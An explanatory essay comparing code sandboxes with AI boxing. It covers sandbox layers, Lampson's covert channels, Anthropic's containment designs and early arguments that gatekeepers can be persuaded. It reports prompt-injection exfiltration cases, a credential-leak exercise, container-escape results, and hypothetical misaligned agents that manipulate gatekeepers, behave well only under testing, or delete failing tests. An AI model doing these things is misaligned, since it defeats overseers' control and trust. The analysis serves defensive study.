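# Boxing an AI agent versus sandboxing the code it runs

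## What is the difference between a code sandbox and an AI box?

A code sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, processes and networks a running program can reach. Programmers use one to run untrusted code without endangering the host, the machine or system around it. An AI box is a setup meant to stop an AI system from affecting the world except through channels its overseers have chosen. The idea comes from writing about AI systems that might be misaligned, meaning that they pursue aims or use methods that the people responsible for them did not want.

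A code sandbox protects a computer from a program, while an AI box also has to protect people, including those who talk to the AI and might be persuaded to let it out. The terms overlap, however. In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) treat AI boxing, containment and confinement as synonyms, and they call the software they hope to build sandboxing software. The older idea of a sandbox is narrower. The *Sandbox* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, includes a definition from 2000 in which an untrusted application runs with only an essential set of permissions, usually without access to the file system or the network. Its example is the Java applet, a small program that web browsers used to download and run.

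### A coding agent fixes a bug

An agent is an AI model that works towards a task over many steps by calling tools, running code and sending messages. A separate program, the agent loop, passes the model's requests to the tools and returns the results. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program sends the model the user's request, instructions and a list of tools. The model produces either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. The program carries out each tool call, appends the result to the text and queries the model again, until the model produces a final message. Each turn can therefore produce both changes made by the tool calls, often to code, and a closing message to the user.

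Suppose a developer asks such an agent to fix a bug that makes an online shop's checkout page reject valid addresses. The model runs on its provider's servers, while the code it writes runs in a container (a common kind of sandbox) that holds little besides a copy of the shop's project. The agent edits a file, runs the tests in the container and writes an explanation of what was wrong and how the change fixes it. The developer reads the explanation, looks over the change and merges it into the real project. The new code then runs on the shop's own servers, with whatever access the shop's software has.

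GitHub, the code-hosting company, sells an arrangement much like this. Its *Application card* for Copilot agents describes a temporary environment that disappears after each session and a firewall that blocks connections to unauthorized hosts. The agent submits its work as a pull request, a proposal to merge a set of changes, and also writes the proposal's description. The user is responsible for checking the result.

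The container in the example holds the copy of the project, the edited files and the processes that run the tests. The model runs outside it, on other machines. The explanation is also outside the container once it appears on the developer's screen, as is the developer's decision to merge.

The agent loop can run inside or outside the sandbox. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how the company's engineers first put everything into one container and later took the loop out, leaving inside only the "hands", where code runs. They also put access tokens beyond the reach of that code. Some tools may lie outside the sandbox as well. Bolin notes that Codex's sandbox covers only the tool that Codex itself supplies for running shell commands, so tools that a user connects from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026),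 a sandbox protects completely only if every relevant effect passes through it. What the developer comes to believe about the bug is a relevant effect that doesn't pass through the sandbox.

### What the box has to hold

The human channel is every route by which an agent's output reaches people and can change what they believe or do. In the bug fix, it includes the explanation, the comments in the code, the summary of the test results and any questions the agent sends. Some of this output is persuasion, which changes minds through reasons a person can inspect, and some could be manipulation, which works by deception or by exploiting weaknesses such as haste. A firewall is not designed to distinguish between them and cannot do so.

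A gatekeeper is a person, or another model, with the power to widen an agent's access or release it. The developer in the example is a gatekeeper in a modest sense. Gatekeepers also decide an agent's latitude, meaning what it may do without asking for approval first. In an ordinary case described in GitHub's card, the agent may report which resources it could not reach and suggest steps to resolve the problem. This is helpful, but it is also a message from inside a restricted environment to somebody who may be able to loosen the restrictions.

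GitHub evidently sees the decision to merge as a risk. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, if a project requires approvals, approval from the person who asked for the work doesn't count, so another reviewer must approve it. Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent* adds that the agent can push code only to branches set aside for it. Automated workflows, some of which have access to secrets, don't run until a person with write access allows them to. These added human checks are useful, though the second reviewer will probably read the same description as the first.

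| | Code sandbox | AI box |
|---|---|---|
| What is inside | A running program, its files and the processes it starts | An agent: the model, its loop, its tools and the code it runs |
| What it protects | The host, its network and the data on them | Everything outside, including the overseers' own judgement |
| Who the adversary is | Buggy or hostile code, and whoever planted it | The agent itself, if it is misaligned |
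| What counts as failure | Code reaches a file, process or network that the rules forbid | The agent causes an effect its overseers did not choose, by any route, including a person it has misled |
| Who can open it | An administrator who changes the settings, or an attacker who finds a flaw | A gatekeeper, who may be reading the agent's messages |
| What it lets out | Results, files and traffic to permitted destinations, whatever they mean | Messages through a few chosen channels, where the meaning is part of the danger |

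A sandbox can thus work exactly as its designers intended while the agent still affects the world through a person. Suppose the change to the checkout page fixes the addresses but also weakens a check on who may see customers' orders, and the agent describes that line as a tidy-up. The code in the container has touched no forbidden file and opened no forbidden connection, but the developer merges the change and the harm happens on the shop's servers. The agent doesn't have to be misaligned for this to happen, since an honest mistake with a confident explanation would be enough. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025), a design guide that treats strong sandboxing as non-negotiable for running arbitrary code, warns that an agent's confident presentation can mislead even experts into approving a fundamentally bad plan. This warning is not a measurement of how often that happens.

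### Lampson's confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a related problem in computer security, in which a customer runs somebody else's program on private data. For example, a firm might put its payroll through another company's tax software. The firm can stop the software from reading anything except the payroll, but it also wants a guarantee that the software will not pass the payroll on to the software's owner. Lampson called the task of constraining a program in this way the confinement problem. A leak is harder to notice than a malfunction because it generally leaves no evidence, whereas a program that works badly produces wrong results.

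Lampson listed the leaks he could think of and sorted them into three kinds of channel.

- **Storage channels** are places where the program can write and an outsider can later read. A temporary file is the plain case. File locks are a subtler one: if the system refuses to open a file that is already open, a program can hold a file open to signal a 1 and close it to signal a 0, and a second program reads the bits by trying to open it. Two more files serve as clocks to keep the programs in step.
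- **Legitimate channels** are outputs that the program is supposed to produce. Lampson's example is the bill for the service, since the owner must get a copy.
- **Covert channels** carry information although nobody built them to. A program that varies how much it computes and how much it reads from disk changes the speed of the whole machine, and another program can observe the changes. With suitable coding the signal gets through however faint it is, if perhaps very slowly.

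(Later writers usually count storage channels as covert too.)

Total isolation, in which the program may call no other program, would stop the leaks, but Lampson thought it impractical. He considered storage fairly easy to police once the designers had found all of it. For the other channels he proposed masking, which requires that the customer be able to determine everything the program puts into them. To mask the bill, the customer calculates it from the vendor's published prices, and the service can only accept or refuse the job. For covert channels, the system has to make the program's visible behaviour match the customer's specification, if necessary by slowing the program down or adding pointless disk reads. A less demanding choice is to tolerate some leakage and limit its rate.

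In that setting, the legitimate channel is one of the easy ones to close. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, the security researcher Steven Lipner concluded in 1975 that storage and legitimate channels can be closed with little loss of efficiency, but that closing covert channels seems to impose an unreasonable performance penalty.

With an agent, the legitimate output becomes the hardest channel to close, because masking assumes that the customer can work out the right output without the program. A customer with a price list can do this for a bill, but a developer who could specify a bug fix and its explanation word for word would have no use for the agent. Blocking all output would be easy, but the developer would not receive the work they are paying for.

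*A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) analyzes an intermediate case in which the customer cannot compute the bill and can judge only whether it is roughly plausible. The customer's only guarantee is then that the leak cannot exceed the capacity of the channel times the number of messages. If she would accept any total from $100.00 to $110.23, the program can choose among 1,024 different bills, so each bill can carry up to $\log_2 1024 = 10$ bits. English prose can carry far more information. An explanation with just ten places where either of two wordings would do has $2^{10} = 1024$ versions, all equally acceptable to the developer.

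Limiting how much information an agent can leak does not necessarily limit the harm. An ordinary program that leaks part of a record is not designed to pick out the most damaging fact. Schroeder de Witt argues that two capable agents with enough shared background knowledge could settle on that fact without using any of the channel's capacity, and would then need to send only its value. Whether somebody has a particular diagnosis, for example, takes one bit to send. On this argument, limiting the leak limits the harm only if the sender is not strategic, the parties lack the shared knowledge to single out a harmful fact, or the remaining capacity is too small to convey it. The argument is theoretical, and some of the experimental support for its assumptions is still preliminary.

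Permitted outputs have already caused a security problem in a product. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a case in Claude Cowork where "the sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated." Cowork is an assistant for office work that runs code in a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system). The code may contact only the network destinations on an allowlist, which had to include Anthropic's own service. An outside researcher showed that instructions hidden in a file could make Claude upload a user's files to an attacker's account on that service.

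Lampson wanted to stop a program from transmitting information to any other program "except its caller". The caller was the party he was protecting, so nothing it received counted as a leak. In an AI box, by contrast, the caller is the overseer, and the messages to the overseer are a large part of the danger. Secrecy rules can't prevent this harm, because the overseer is meant to receive the messages and the damage depends on what she does next. The closer match is a program that does not perform as advertised, a problem Lampson mentioned but set aside. He saw no general technical solution to it short of certifying the program. His customer at least had the wrong results as evidence, whereas an agent can deliver wrong results together with an argument that they are right.

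### Where the two overlap

An AI box still needs a sound sandbox, because an agent that can reach the network directly has no need to persuade anyone. Babcock and colleagues propose building a prototype that combines several existing containment tools, so that a flaw in one would not compromise the whole system. They name seven subproblems, including human factors, technical mechanisms and tripwires (monitors that shut the system down if it seems to behave dangerously).

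The same three researchers want a box so that they can test AI systems reliably. In *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), they expected prudent teams to test human-level systems heavily before use, and a test is useless if the system can tamper with it. They therefore think disconnecting the machine from the internet is not enough, because that leaves the tests and the monitoring unprotected. They regard containment as a tool for developing systems that are safe for other reasons, not as a long-term solution.

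Commercial sandboxes now do part of what an AI box is meant to do. Anthropic says Cowork's virtual machine is there partly in case Claude behaves in a misaligned way. In the first version, the agent loop also ran inside the machine, and no component outside could grant an exception. In Claude Code, the company's coding agent, a process outside the sandbox decides whether to enforce it for each command, so a persuasive planted instruction or a tired user's click can let a command run outside it. Anthropic later moved Cowork's loop outside the virtual machine too, because the whole product had been unusable when the machine failed to start. The engineers judge that this weakened security only minimally, since the machine still controls which files and networks the agent's code can reach.

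Sealing the box completely would remove the human channel, but also most of the reason for having the agent. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) defines a contained machine as one that leaks no classified information through its computation or its output. It then discusses the philosopher David Chalmers's observation that if a machine is completely imprisoned in a virtual world, all information about the real world is classified, so the machine cannot help with any real problem. *Leakproofing the singularity* (Yampolskiy, 2011), which defined the AI confinement problem, sought only a protocol that might delay the harm from a superintelligent system while people still benefited from it. The most restricted design that is still useful is the oracle, a boxed AI that may only answer questions, and even it needs a human channel because somebody has to read the answers.

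## What does a code sandbox stop, and what does it leave open?

A code sandbox usually combines several mechanisms, each limiting something different. Suppose the agent fixing the checkout page needs a newer library of postal address rules. The model requests a shell command (a line of text that tells a computer to run a program) to download the library and then run the shop's tests. The agent loop starts the command in the sandbox. Somebody may have tampered with the library, the model may have picked the wrong one, or a web page it read may have contained planted instructions (prompt injection). The sandbox applies the same limits in every case because they don't depend on why the command is running.

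Products combine the layers below in different ways, but many people use none of them. *SideKernel* (2026), which presents a sandbox for Apple computers, reports that most users of coding agents run them without a sandbox, though its evidence is anecdotal.

### One command, layer by layer

The command starts as a process with a restricted view of the machine. On Linux, a container gives the process its own file system, process list and network connection, so the tests can't see or interfere with the developer's browser or email program. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents*, a guide for companies that run agents themselves, also lists limits on memory and on the number of processes, which keep a runaway test from using up the machine's resources. This isolation depends on the kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles every program's requests for files, memory and network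 access. A container shares the host's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel could let the command escape.

Programs use the kernel's services through system calls, and most programs need only some of these calls. A system-call filter blocks the others. The default filter in Docker, a popular container program, blocks about 44. This gives the command fewer ways to reach a flaw in the kernel. But the filter checks only the call's number and direct arguments. It can't read a file's name, which is stored elsewhere in memory, so it can block opening files altogether but can't distinguish the address library from a file of passwords. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)*, system-call filtering "isn't a sandbox" and is meant as a tool for people building one. Its protection depends on their choosing the right calls to allow and on the kernel handling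 those calls safely.

A stronger option is to keep the command away from the host's kernel. gVisor does this with a user-space kernel, an ordinary program that stands in for the real one. According to gVisor's *Security Model*, it never passes a system call straight to the host. It carries out each call with its own code, which can make only a short list of host calls. To escape, an attacker would have to take over gVisor and then break out through the limited part of the host it can reach. Anthropic puts the overhead at roughly zero for pure computation, but work that constantly opens and closes files can run 10 to 200 times slower, which matters for a test suite with thousands of small files.

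A virtual machine, such as the one in Cowork, gives the command its own kernel. Firecracker, which runs stripped-down virtual machines, can start one in under 125 milliseconds. The protection depends on the hypervisor (the program that creates the virtual machine) and on the code that imitates the machine's devices. gVisor's developers warn against assuming that a virtual machine is safer just because it uses special hardware. They also say that gVisor offers little protection against hardware side channels, through which code infers another program's data from traces left in a shared processor. These channels are similar to Lampson's covert channels, and a virtual machine isn't guaranteed to protect against them any better than gVisor does.

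The next layer determines which files the command can see. The developer mounts the shop's project, which makes that folder appear inside the sandbox. A read-only mount would stop the command from changing the project, but the agent is there to change the code. A compromise is to store its changes separately, so the developer can inspect them before applying or discarding them. Whoever chooses which folders to mount needs to know what is in them, because even a read-only project could contain a settings file with the password to the customer database.

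Writable folders raise a further problem if they hold the agent's own settings files. Anthropic explains in its documentation for Claude Code's sandbox that a command able to edit these files could grant itself permissions or add a program that runs outside the sandbox. The sandbox therefore blocks commands from writing to them, even inside folders that are otherwise writable.

The command needs network access to download the library. It can't connect directly and can reach only a proxy, a relay program outside the sandbox that checks the name of each destination against the allowlist. The proxy allows the download because the registry that publishes the library is on the list, but it would refuse a connection to an unknown server. In Claude Code, the proxy doesn't decrypt traffic by default, so it checks the name the command supplies but can't read what the command sends. Anthropic warns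 that code may be able to disguise its real destination. This layer also depends on whoever wrote the allowlist having considered everything that each permitted address can do.

Finally, the registry may require an access token. It is safest for a proxy outside the sandbox to add the token to each request as it leaves, so that the command never holds it. A tampered library then can't steal the token, but it can still make requests that the proxy will add the token to, with the token's full permissions.

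In a July 2026 post, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) distinguishes whether an agent can reach a resource from what it may do there. In its example, an agent trying to book a gym class cancelled a stranger's reservation. The agent had legitimate access to the booking service, which didn't check whose reservation the agent was cancelling. Isolation would not have prevented this, because the agent used only a service it was allowed to reach.

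### Three products, three boundaries

In its May 2026 account, Anthropic describes how it combined such layers for three products. The engineers chose each product's boundaries according to how well its users can supervise an agent.

| | claude.ai | Claude Code | Claude Cowork, first version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the code runs | In a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers | On the user's machine, in a sandbox built from the operating system's own tools | In a virtual machine on the user's machine |
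| What the boundary protects | Anthropic's systems, and customers from one another | Files outside the project, from changes; the network, from unapproved connections | Everything on the computer outside the folders the user shares |
| What the agent can still damage | A temporary container | The project | The shared folders |
| What it asks of the user | No technical judgement | Enough skill to judge a shell command | A choice of folders, but no judgement of commands |

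Code that Claude writes in claude.ai, the chat product, runs in a container and never on the user's computer. The container disappears after the session, so the code can do little damage, but the agent can also do little with the user's own files. Most of the preparation for launch was traditional security work on Anthropic's network and internal services.

Claude Code works with the developer's own files. At launch it could read freely but had to ask before it wrote a file, ran a command or used the network. Anthropic reasoned that developers could understand the requests, but within weeks users were less attentive to them. The company then added a sandbox where commands can write to the project but have no network access by default.

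According to Anthropic, Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, and if it can't start, Claude Code normally runs commands without it. Sandboxed commands can read almost the whole computer, including any password files the user hasn't excluded. When the sandbox blocks a command, Claude may try to run it again outside the sandbox. Depending on the settings, approval for the retry comes from the user, from a second model that reviews commands, or from a rule the user accepted earlier. The most permissive mode requires no approval. Users and administrators can turn these retries off.

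A boundary also has to be in place before untrusted code runs. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws that took effect before Claude Code asked for the user's consent. In the most direct case, a developer who opened someone else's project to review it could trigger an attacker's code, because Claude Code read the project's settings before asking whether to trust the folder. The engineers fixed this by making Claude Code ask before it reads the settings.

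A fixed boundary can be valuable when a person has already been fooled. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that read like routine instructions but included a request to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude complied in 24 of 25 runs. All the runs used the same prompt, so this isn't a general failure rate, but the reason Claude failed applies more widely. The instruction came from the user, whose wishes the model is supposed to follow, and it didn't look like an attack. Anthropic concludes that only limits on files and network connections would have stopped the credentials from being sent.

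Training helps more when the instructions come from elsewhere. On a prompt injection benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5 to 6% after 100 attempts that adapted to its responses. A patient attacker can make 100 attempts, so Anthropic uses training alongside the boundary rather than in place of it.

Anthropic doesn't expect Cowork's users, who are office workers, to know what a shell command will delete, so it wanted a boundary that was always on and didn't depend on how anyone answered a prompt. Cowork's virtual machine contains only the folders that the user has shared, and passwords stay outside it in the computer's own store. Two of its six main isolation mechanisms work from outside the virtual machine's kernel and would survive if the agent gained full control inside. The isolation also shut out the monitoring software that companies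 install to detect attacks. Administrators can collect logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this isn't the same as watching live.

### Where the agent loop runs

Whether "Claude runs in a virtual machine" describes the whole agent depends on where the agent loop runs, because the loop selects the tool that handles each request.

The first version of Cowork enclosed the agent as well as the code it ran. The agent's loop ran inside the virtual machine, and no outside component could grant exceptions. Every tool call started inside the machine, where Claude had an ordinary user's permissions. However, the model ran elsewhere, so the loop had to contact it over the network, and users could extend the agent's reach by adding connectors to other services.

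The later version enclosed only the code. Because the agent loop ran on the user's computer, Claude could still respond when the virtual machine failed to start and help work out what had gone wrong. The engineers also moved out local MCP servers, which are small programs that connect an agent to other software. These had been hard to audit inside the virtual machine and tended to break when it was updated, and some needed to reach programs on the user's computer, such as databases.

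Anthropic's judgement that the move weakened security only slightly is fair for the code. But according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, the loop in this design also reads and writes files in the connected folders, fetches web pages and runs the MCP servers that come with plug-ins, all on the user's computer. The application's own permission system, rather than the virtual machine, limits these actions. The May account says that the weakest layer tends to be the one a company has built itself, which is a reason to trust the permission system less than the hypervisor.

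The default has since changed again. Cowork sessions now normally run on Anthropic's servers, with the agent loop back in the same temporary sandbox as the code. A proxy that the sandbox can't alter enforces the network rules, and the tokens for connected services stay outside the sandbox. When a task needs a file on the user's computer, the request goes through the desktop application, which checks it against the folders and permissions the user has set.

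Security is another reason to keep the loop away from the code. In the first design of Managed Agents, the hosted service whose loop Anthropic later moved out of its container, Claude's code ran next to the access tokens. An attacker only had to plant an instruction that got Claude to read its own environment, and could then use the tokens to start new sessions without restrictions. Anthropic considered issuing tokens with narrower permissions, but decided that this would mean guessing what an increasingly capable model couldn't do with them, so it put the tokens out of reach instead.

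The other motives were practical. Before the separation, the whole session was lost when a container failed, and engineers could hardly investigate because the container often held customers' data. Afterward, sessions no longer had to wait for a container they might never use, and the median delay before the first output fell by roughly 60%. OpenAI made a similar separation in its toolkit for building agents in April 2026. OpenAI's *The next evolution of the Agents SDK* gives much the same reasons, namely keeping credentials away from code the model writes and letting a task survive the loss of its container.

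If the loop runs inside the sandbox, a single boundary covers all the tools, but untrusted code may be able to reach the loop's secrets. Running the loop outside makes the secrets safer, but its own tools then have whatever access its surroundings give them, and exceptions to the sandbox can happen there. A user can avoid much of this tradeoff with two boundaries, one around the loop and a tighter one around the code. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* describes this option for Claude Code, whose built-in sandbox covers only shell commands. Running the entire program in a container or virtual machine also encloses its file tools and MCP servers, though the user's prompts and the files that Claude reads still go to the company that runs the model.

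### The approved address

In Cowork, hidden instructions led Claude to send a user's documents to an attacker's account. The flaw became public soon after the product's launch, as The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch* reported. Isolation did not fail, since the agent read only files that the user had shared and contacted only an approved address.

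Anthropic now regards each allowlist entry as permission to use every function available at that address, whereas it used to think of the allowlist as a list of safe destinations. Cowork needed only access to the model, but the same address also accepted file uploads for any customer's account. In the checkout example, a developer who allows GitHub so that the agent can fetch code also allows access to a site where anyone can open an account and store files. Anthropic's documentation gives github.com as an example of an entry broad enough to let data leak.

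To fix the flaw, Anthropic added a check inside the virtual machine that lets a request through only if it carries that session's token. This closes the route to other people's accounts, but it doesn't assess whether a document should leave the virtual machine. The engineers note that the proxy they had written failed, while the hypervisor, the system-call filter and gVisor were dependable. Their advice to prefer well-tested components is sensible, but the proxy correctly enforced the list it had, so one with decades of testing would have let the same files through.

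Logs of the agent's actions may not help much either. According to Anthropic, once planted text has steered an agent into sending data, the log shows only a successful, authorized request. This makes the leak as hard to notice as those Lampson described. CoSAI recommends treating every permitted channel as one that could leak data, including the connection to the model, which every agent needs.

Isolation itself can fail. Capable agents have broken out through flaws in the software that enforces it. One of them, Claude Mythos Preview, has saturated the container-escape benchmark introduced in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026).

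### Believing what comes out

Suppose none of this goes wrong. The command downloads a genuine library from the registry, the tests run, and the agent reports that they all pass and that the checkout page now accepts the addresses it used to reject. The layers have controlled whether a process may start, which system calls it may make, which folders it may open, where it may connect and whose token goes on the request. The developer can be reasonably confident that the command did not touch the rest of the computer.

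The developer knows much less about whether the agent's report is true. The agent might have made the tests pass by deleting the one that failed, which would only require changing files it had permission to edit. No configuration of these layers can distinguish a true report from a false one, because both are text written where the agent is allowed to write.

Anthropic has software that can inspect what tools return before Claude reads it, and a company could use a similar classifier to check the agent's messages to people. That classifier would be another gatekeeper that has to judge whether a message is honest or harmful, and it could be wrong, as a human reviewer could. Even with one, somebody still has to decide whether the agent's explanation is true and whether the change should go into the shop.

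## Why did early writers expect the human operator to be the weak point?

The first writers on AI boxes worried about a person in roughly the position of the developer deciding whether to trust the agent's bug fix. But they had in mind a superintelligence, an AI whose abilities far exceed those of the cleverest people. Nobody had such a system to study, so they argued from analogies and from what they knew of people. Most of the argument is in four texts written between 1993 and 2014.

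### From Vinge's prisoner to Bostrom's gatekeepers

Eric Drexler, a writer on nanotechnology, had proposed that people could use superhuman machines safely by confining them, or by building rules into them, and then examining their results. Vinge (1993), a mathematician and science-fiction writer, replied in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that confinement was "intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house with only a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. While a master spends one minute reading a message, the prisoner has almost two years to prepare the next one. Vinge thought that over a period of years the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that incidentally set them free.

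The prisoner in Vinge's analogy is no wiser than an ordinary person and only thinks faster. Vinge called this weak superhumanity. He expected strong superhumanity to differ in kind, since a dog's mind running at high speed for a thousand years would probably never reach a human insight. His case against confinement therefore requires only faster thinking. But the analogy slightly overstates the prisoner's advantage. Time to think doesn't supply facts about the masters, and the prisoner waits years for each reply that could show whether a guess about them was right. The prisoner is also human and already knows how people work, which a boxed AI would have to learn.

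Yudkowsky (2002), in *AI-Box Experiments*, shifted attention from the advice to the gatekeeper's will. His mailing-list post opens with a dialogue. One speaker proposes sealed hardware with a single channel to the original programmers, so that the AI can't get out until they are convinced it is safe. The other replies that this might hold an AI less intelligent than a human, but that a more intelligent one would simply convince them to release it, because "Humans are not secure." The first speaker insists on always being able to say no, and the other answers that the AI would make you want to say yes. This claim is bolder than Vinge's because it concerns someone who has decided in advance not to give in and who sees only text. Yudkowsky offered to test it with a role-play game.

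In a talk reported in dw2blog's *the leakproof singularity* (2009), David Chalmers recommended developing AI inside simulated worlds that nothing inside could escape, and called this the safest route to very advanced AI. But in his 2010 paper *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, he concluded that a truly leakproof arrangement is impossible, or at least pointless, because merely observing the system lets information out.

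Chalmers also argued that a leakproof box would have to keep out knowledge of people, including any hints in the simulated world that somebody had designed it. A system that has read human writing can model human psychology, so it could behave in ways that lead its observers to release it, even if it never addresses them. Today's language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so they already fail Chalmers's condition.

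Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) lists boxing among several methods for limiting what an AI can do. It separates physical containment, which restricts the machine's means of acting on the world, from informational containment, which restricts what its messages may carry. Physical barriers can have unexpected gaps. A computer with no transmitter might still produce radio waves by moving electrons in particular patterns, so Bostrom suggests a metal enclosure. According to a summary of the chapter published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he is fairly relaxed about physical containment but sceptical about informational containment, largely because people have to operate it. The programmers are the gatekeepers during development, and the owner may be one later.

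Bostrom also explains why a gatekeeper can't rely on a probation period, in which an AI is released gradually as it builds up a record of good behaviour. An AI capable of planning would know that bad behaviour would keep it inside, so it would behave well during the tests whatever its aims were. It could mislead its gatekeepers this way without arguing for anything.

### The argument in steps

The four texts support an argument that none of them sets out in quite this form.

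1. A box is useful only if some of the AI's output reaches people.
2. People act on what they read, and some of their actions affect the world outside the box.
3. A mind much better than ours at modelling people could choose output that makes them act for it.
4. Therefore, a useful box around such a mind is not secure.

"Secure" has its usual meaning in computer security, where a barrier should hold against an adversary who is trying to get past it. The argument doesn't have to show that the AI would try, and it establishes only that the box could fail. Chalmers goes further and holds that a superintelligence that wants to escape almost certainly will. That claim needs a stronger third premise, that such a mind could nearly always find output that works on whoever is reading.

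*Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. It argues that total containment is impossible in principle because computing itself limits what one program can determine about another in every possible case. This argument would apply even if the gatekeepers were immune to persuasion, but it gives no estimate of how likely any particular box is to fail.

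Most of these writers saw some value in boxes. Bostrom considered physical confinement a useful extra precaution whose main danger was a false sense of security. Chalmers thought that starting an early AI in a virtual world was almost certainly safer than giving it a body, and that people could expect to observe it for at least an initial period without handing over control. By 2020, according to Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI*, the general view was that limits on an AI's capabilities were at best temporary safety measures.

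### How much output, and to whom?

Sealing the box completely and keeping the AI only for study would not get around the first premise. As Bostrom points out, observing the AI breaks the isolation. He counts power consumption, memory use and any traces left after a shutdown as output. An AI that expected an inspection might malfunction in the way most likely to make people restart it. This is a version of Lampson's covert channel in which the receiver is a person who doesn't know there is a message.

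The amount of output still matters a great deal. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers remarks that the greatest danger of leakage comes from simulations that somebody observes. He imagines superintelligent beings running millions of simulated universes unattended and collecting statistics at the end. The statistics are output too, but a table of averages gives an inhabitant of one universe very little room to influence whoever reads it. Babcock's slides on containment attach a similar qualification to the claim that a superintelligence should do at least as well as the human players in Yudkowsky's game: "if it can have a conversation with a human". The first premise is true of any useful box, but the argument depends more heavily on the third premise when the system can say less.

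The second premise is hard to deny, since nobody would read output that could never affect what they did. The possible harm depends on what the reader is able to do. Somebody who can't open the box may still be able to merge code, move money or pass on a recommendation.

Neither premise has anything to do with superintelligence. Both are true of the agent that repairs the checkout page.

### Would the right words exist, and could the AI find them?

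The third premise is that at least one message the channel allows would get a given gatekeeper to do what the AI wants, and that the AI can find such a message before a clumsy attempt puts the gatekeeper on guard. The first part is a claim about people, and the second is a claim about the AI. Greater intelligence improves the search, but it doesn't help if no such message exists.

The first speaker in Yudkowsky's dialogue believes that no message could persuade a gatekeeper to release the AI, because a gatekeeper can always say no. But the gatekeeper might stop wanting to say no. The speaker can't imagine anything that would change their mind, which is weak evidence that nothing would, since the AI is by assumption better at thinking of such things. Equally, failing to rule out a persuasive message doesn't show that one exists.

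A gatekeeper could instead follow a fixed rule never to release the AI, whatever it says, and this would work for as long as the gatekeeper kept to it. However, the plan in the dialogue was to hold the AI until the programmers were convinced that it was safe, and they could not carry out that plan if nothing would convince them. Chalmers's plan also depends on people being open to evidence of safety. They would observe the system, then allow limited communication, and later connect it to machinery in the real world. At each stage they would have to judge whether the AI was safe, and a misaligned AI would have every reason to supply evidence that it was. The fixed rule avoids this problem by making the box permanent, but the gatekeeper would still be reading the AI's output.

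Beyond some point, greater intelligence may also stop making a speaker more persuasive. Perhaps some people will not abandon a firm commitment for any argument, and a speaker who is already very skilled has little left to gain. Bostrom warns against judging this from experience with other people. He thinks the gap in intelligence between an average person and a scientific genius is trivial compared with the gap between any person and a superintelligence, which might be closer to the gap between a human and a beetle.

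That comparison only partly favours Bostrom. People control beetles easily, but they do it by changing the beetles' surroundings with traps and bait. A boxed AI can't change the gatekeeper's surroundings and has to work through messages. But people understand language and beetles don't, so messages can do more to a person than to a beetle. The analogy doesn't show how much more, which is partly an empirical question. Evidence from human persuaders is limited here because, as Bostrom notes, a superintelligence can talk a gatekeeper into whatever a human can, but a human's failure wouldn't show that a superintelligence must fail.

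Several gatekeepers ought to be harder to persuade than one. If release requires the consent of $n$ people, and each would independently agree with probability $p$, the AI succeeds with probability $p^n$. With $p = 0.5$, going from one gatekeeper to three cuts its chances from 50% to 12.5%. But the assumption of independence is doubtful, because people on the same project read the same messages and share the same hopes for it, so an argument that persuades one of them may well persuade the rest. The first person persuaded can also argue for release, and the others may trust a colleague more than they trust the AI.

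The formula also assumes that no gatekeeper can act alone. Yudkowsky's rules for the game allow only one gatekeeper but list committees among possible later variants. In one of these, every member is physically able to free the AI, though they have the right to do so only together. The AI may speak to any member in secret, and that member may tell the others the truth about the conversation or lie. Adding members could weaken the box here, because each one is another person who might open it alone.

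### Three routes through people

A person might release a boxed AI, follow advice from it that nobody can check, or help it from outside the project. Discussions of escape often treat these as the same, though they require quite different things of the AI.

Yudkowsky's dialogue is about release, in which the gatekeeper knowingly opens the box after coming to believe or feel that this is right. The AI doesn't necessarily need a trick. Chalmers points out that it could describe the good it would do outside, such as curing diseases and saving people who would otherwise die in the coming days and months. These claims might be true, in which case the AI would be persuading the gatekeeper rather than manipulating them, and the gatekeeper would have to weigh real benefits against a risk they can't measure. Release is still probably the hardest of the three for the AI, because the gatekeeper knows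 which decision is dangerous and can prepare for it.

An AI that gives advice nobody can check could escape without anyone deciding to release it. A reader accepts a plan, a design or a piece of code because it looks useful, and it then has effects the reader couldn't foresee. Vinge's prisoner gets out this way, but Yudkowsky's rules deliberately exclude it. Under those rules, a gatekeeper doesn't lose the game by accepting a complex blueprint for a nanotechnology factory, or by granting internet access that is supposedly only for receiving information, although a real AI could obviously use either to escape. (A request for a web page can carry a message outward in the address.) The game therefore tests only whether a gatekeeper will voluntarily release the AI.

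This route depends on how hard the output is to check. If an AI claims that two numbers multiply to give a third, anyone can check the multiplication, however well the AI understands human psychology. No such test covers all the effects of a blueprint or an economic policy. In the checkout example, the developer can easily test whether the page accepts the addresses it used to reject, but the tests won't reveal that the change also exposes customers' orders unless somebody thought to test for that. Drexler's proposal relied on people examining the results, and Vinge's objection is most convincing where they can't do that thoroughly.

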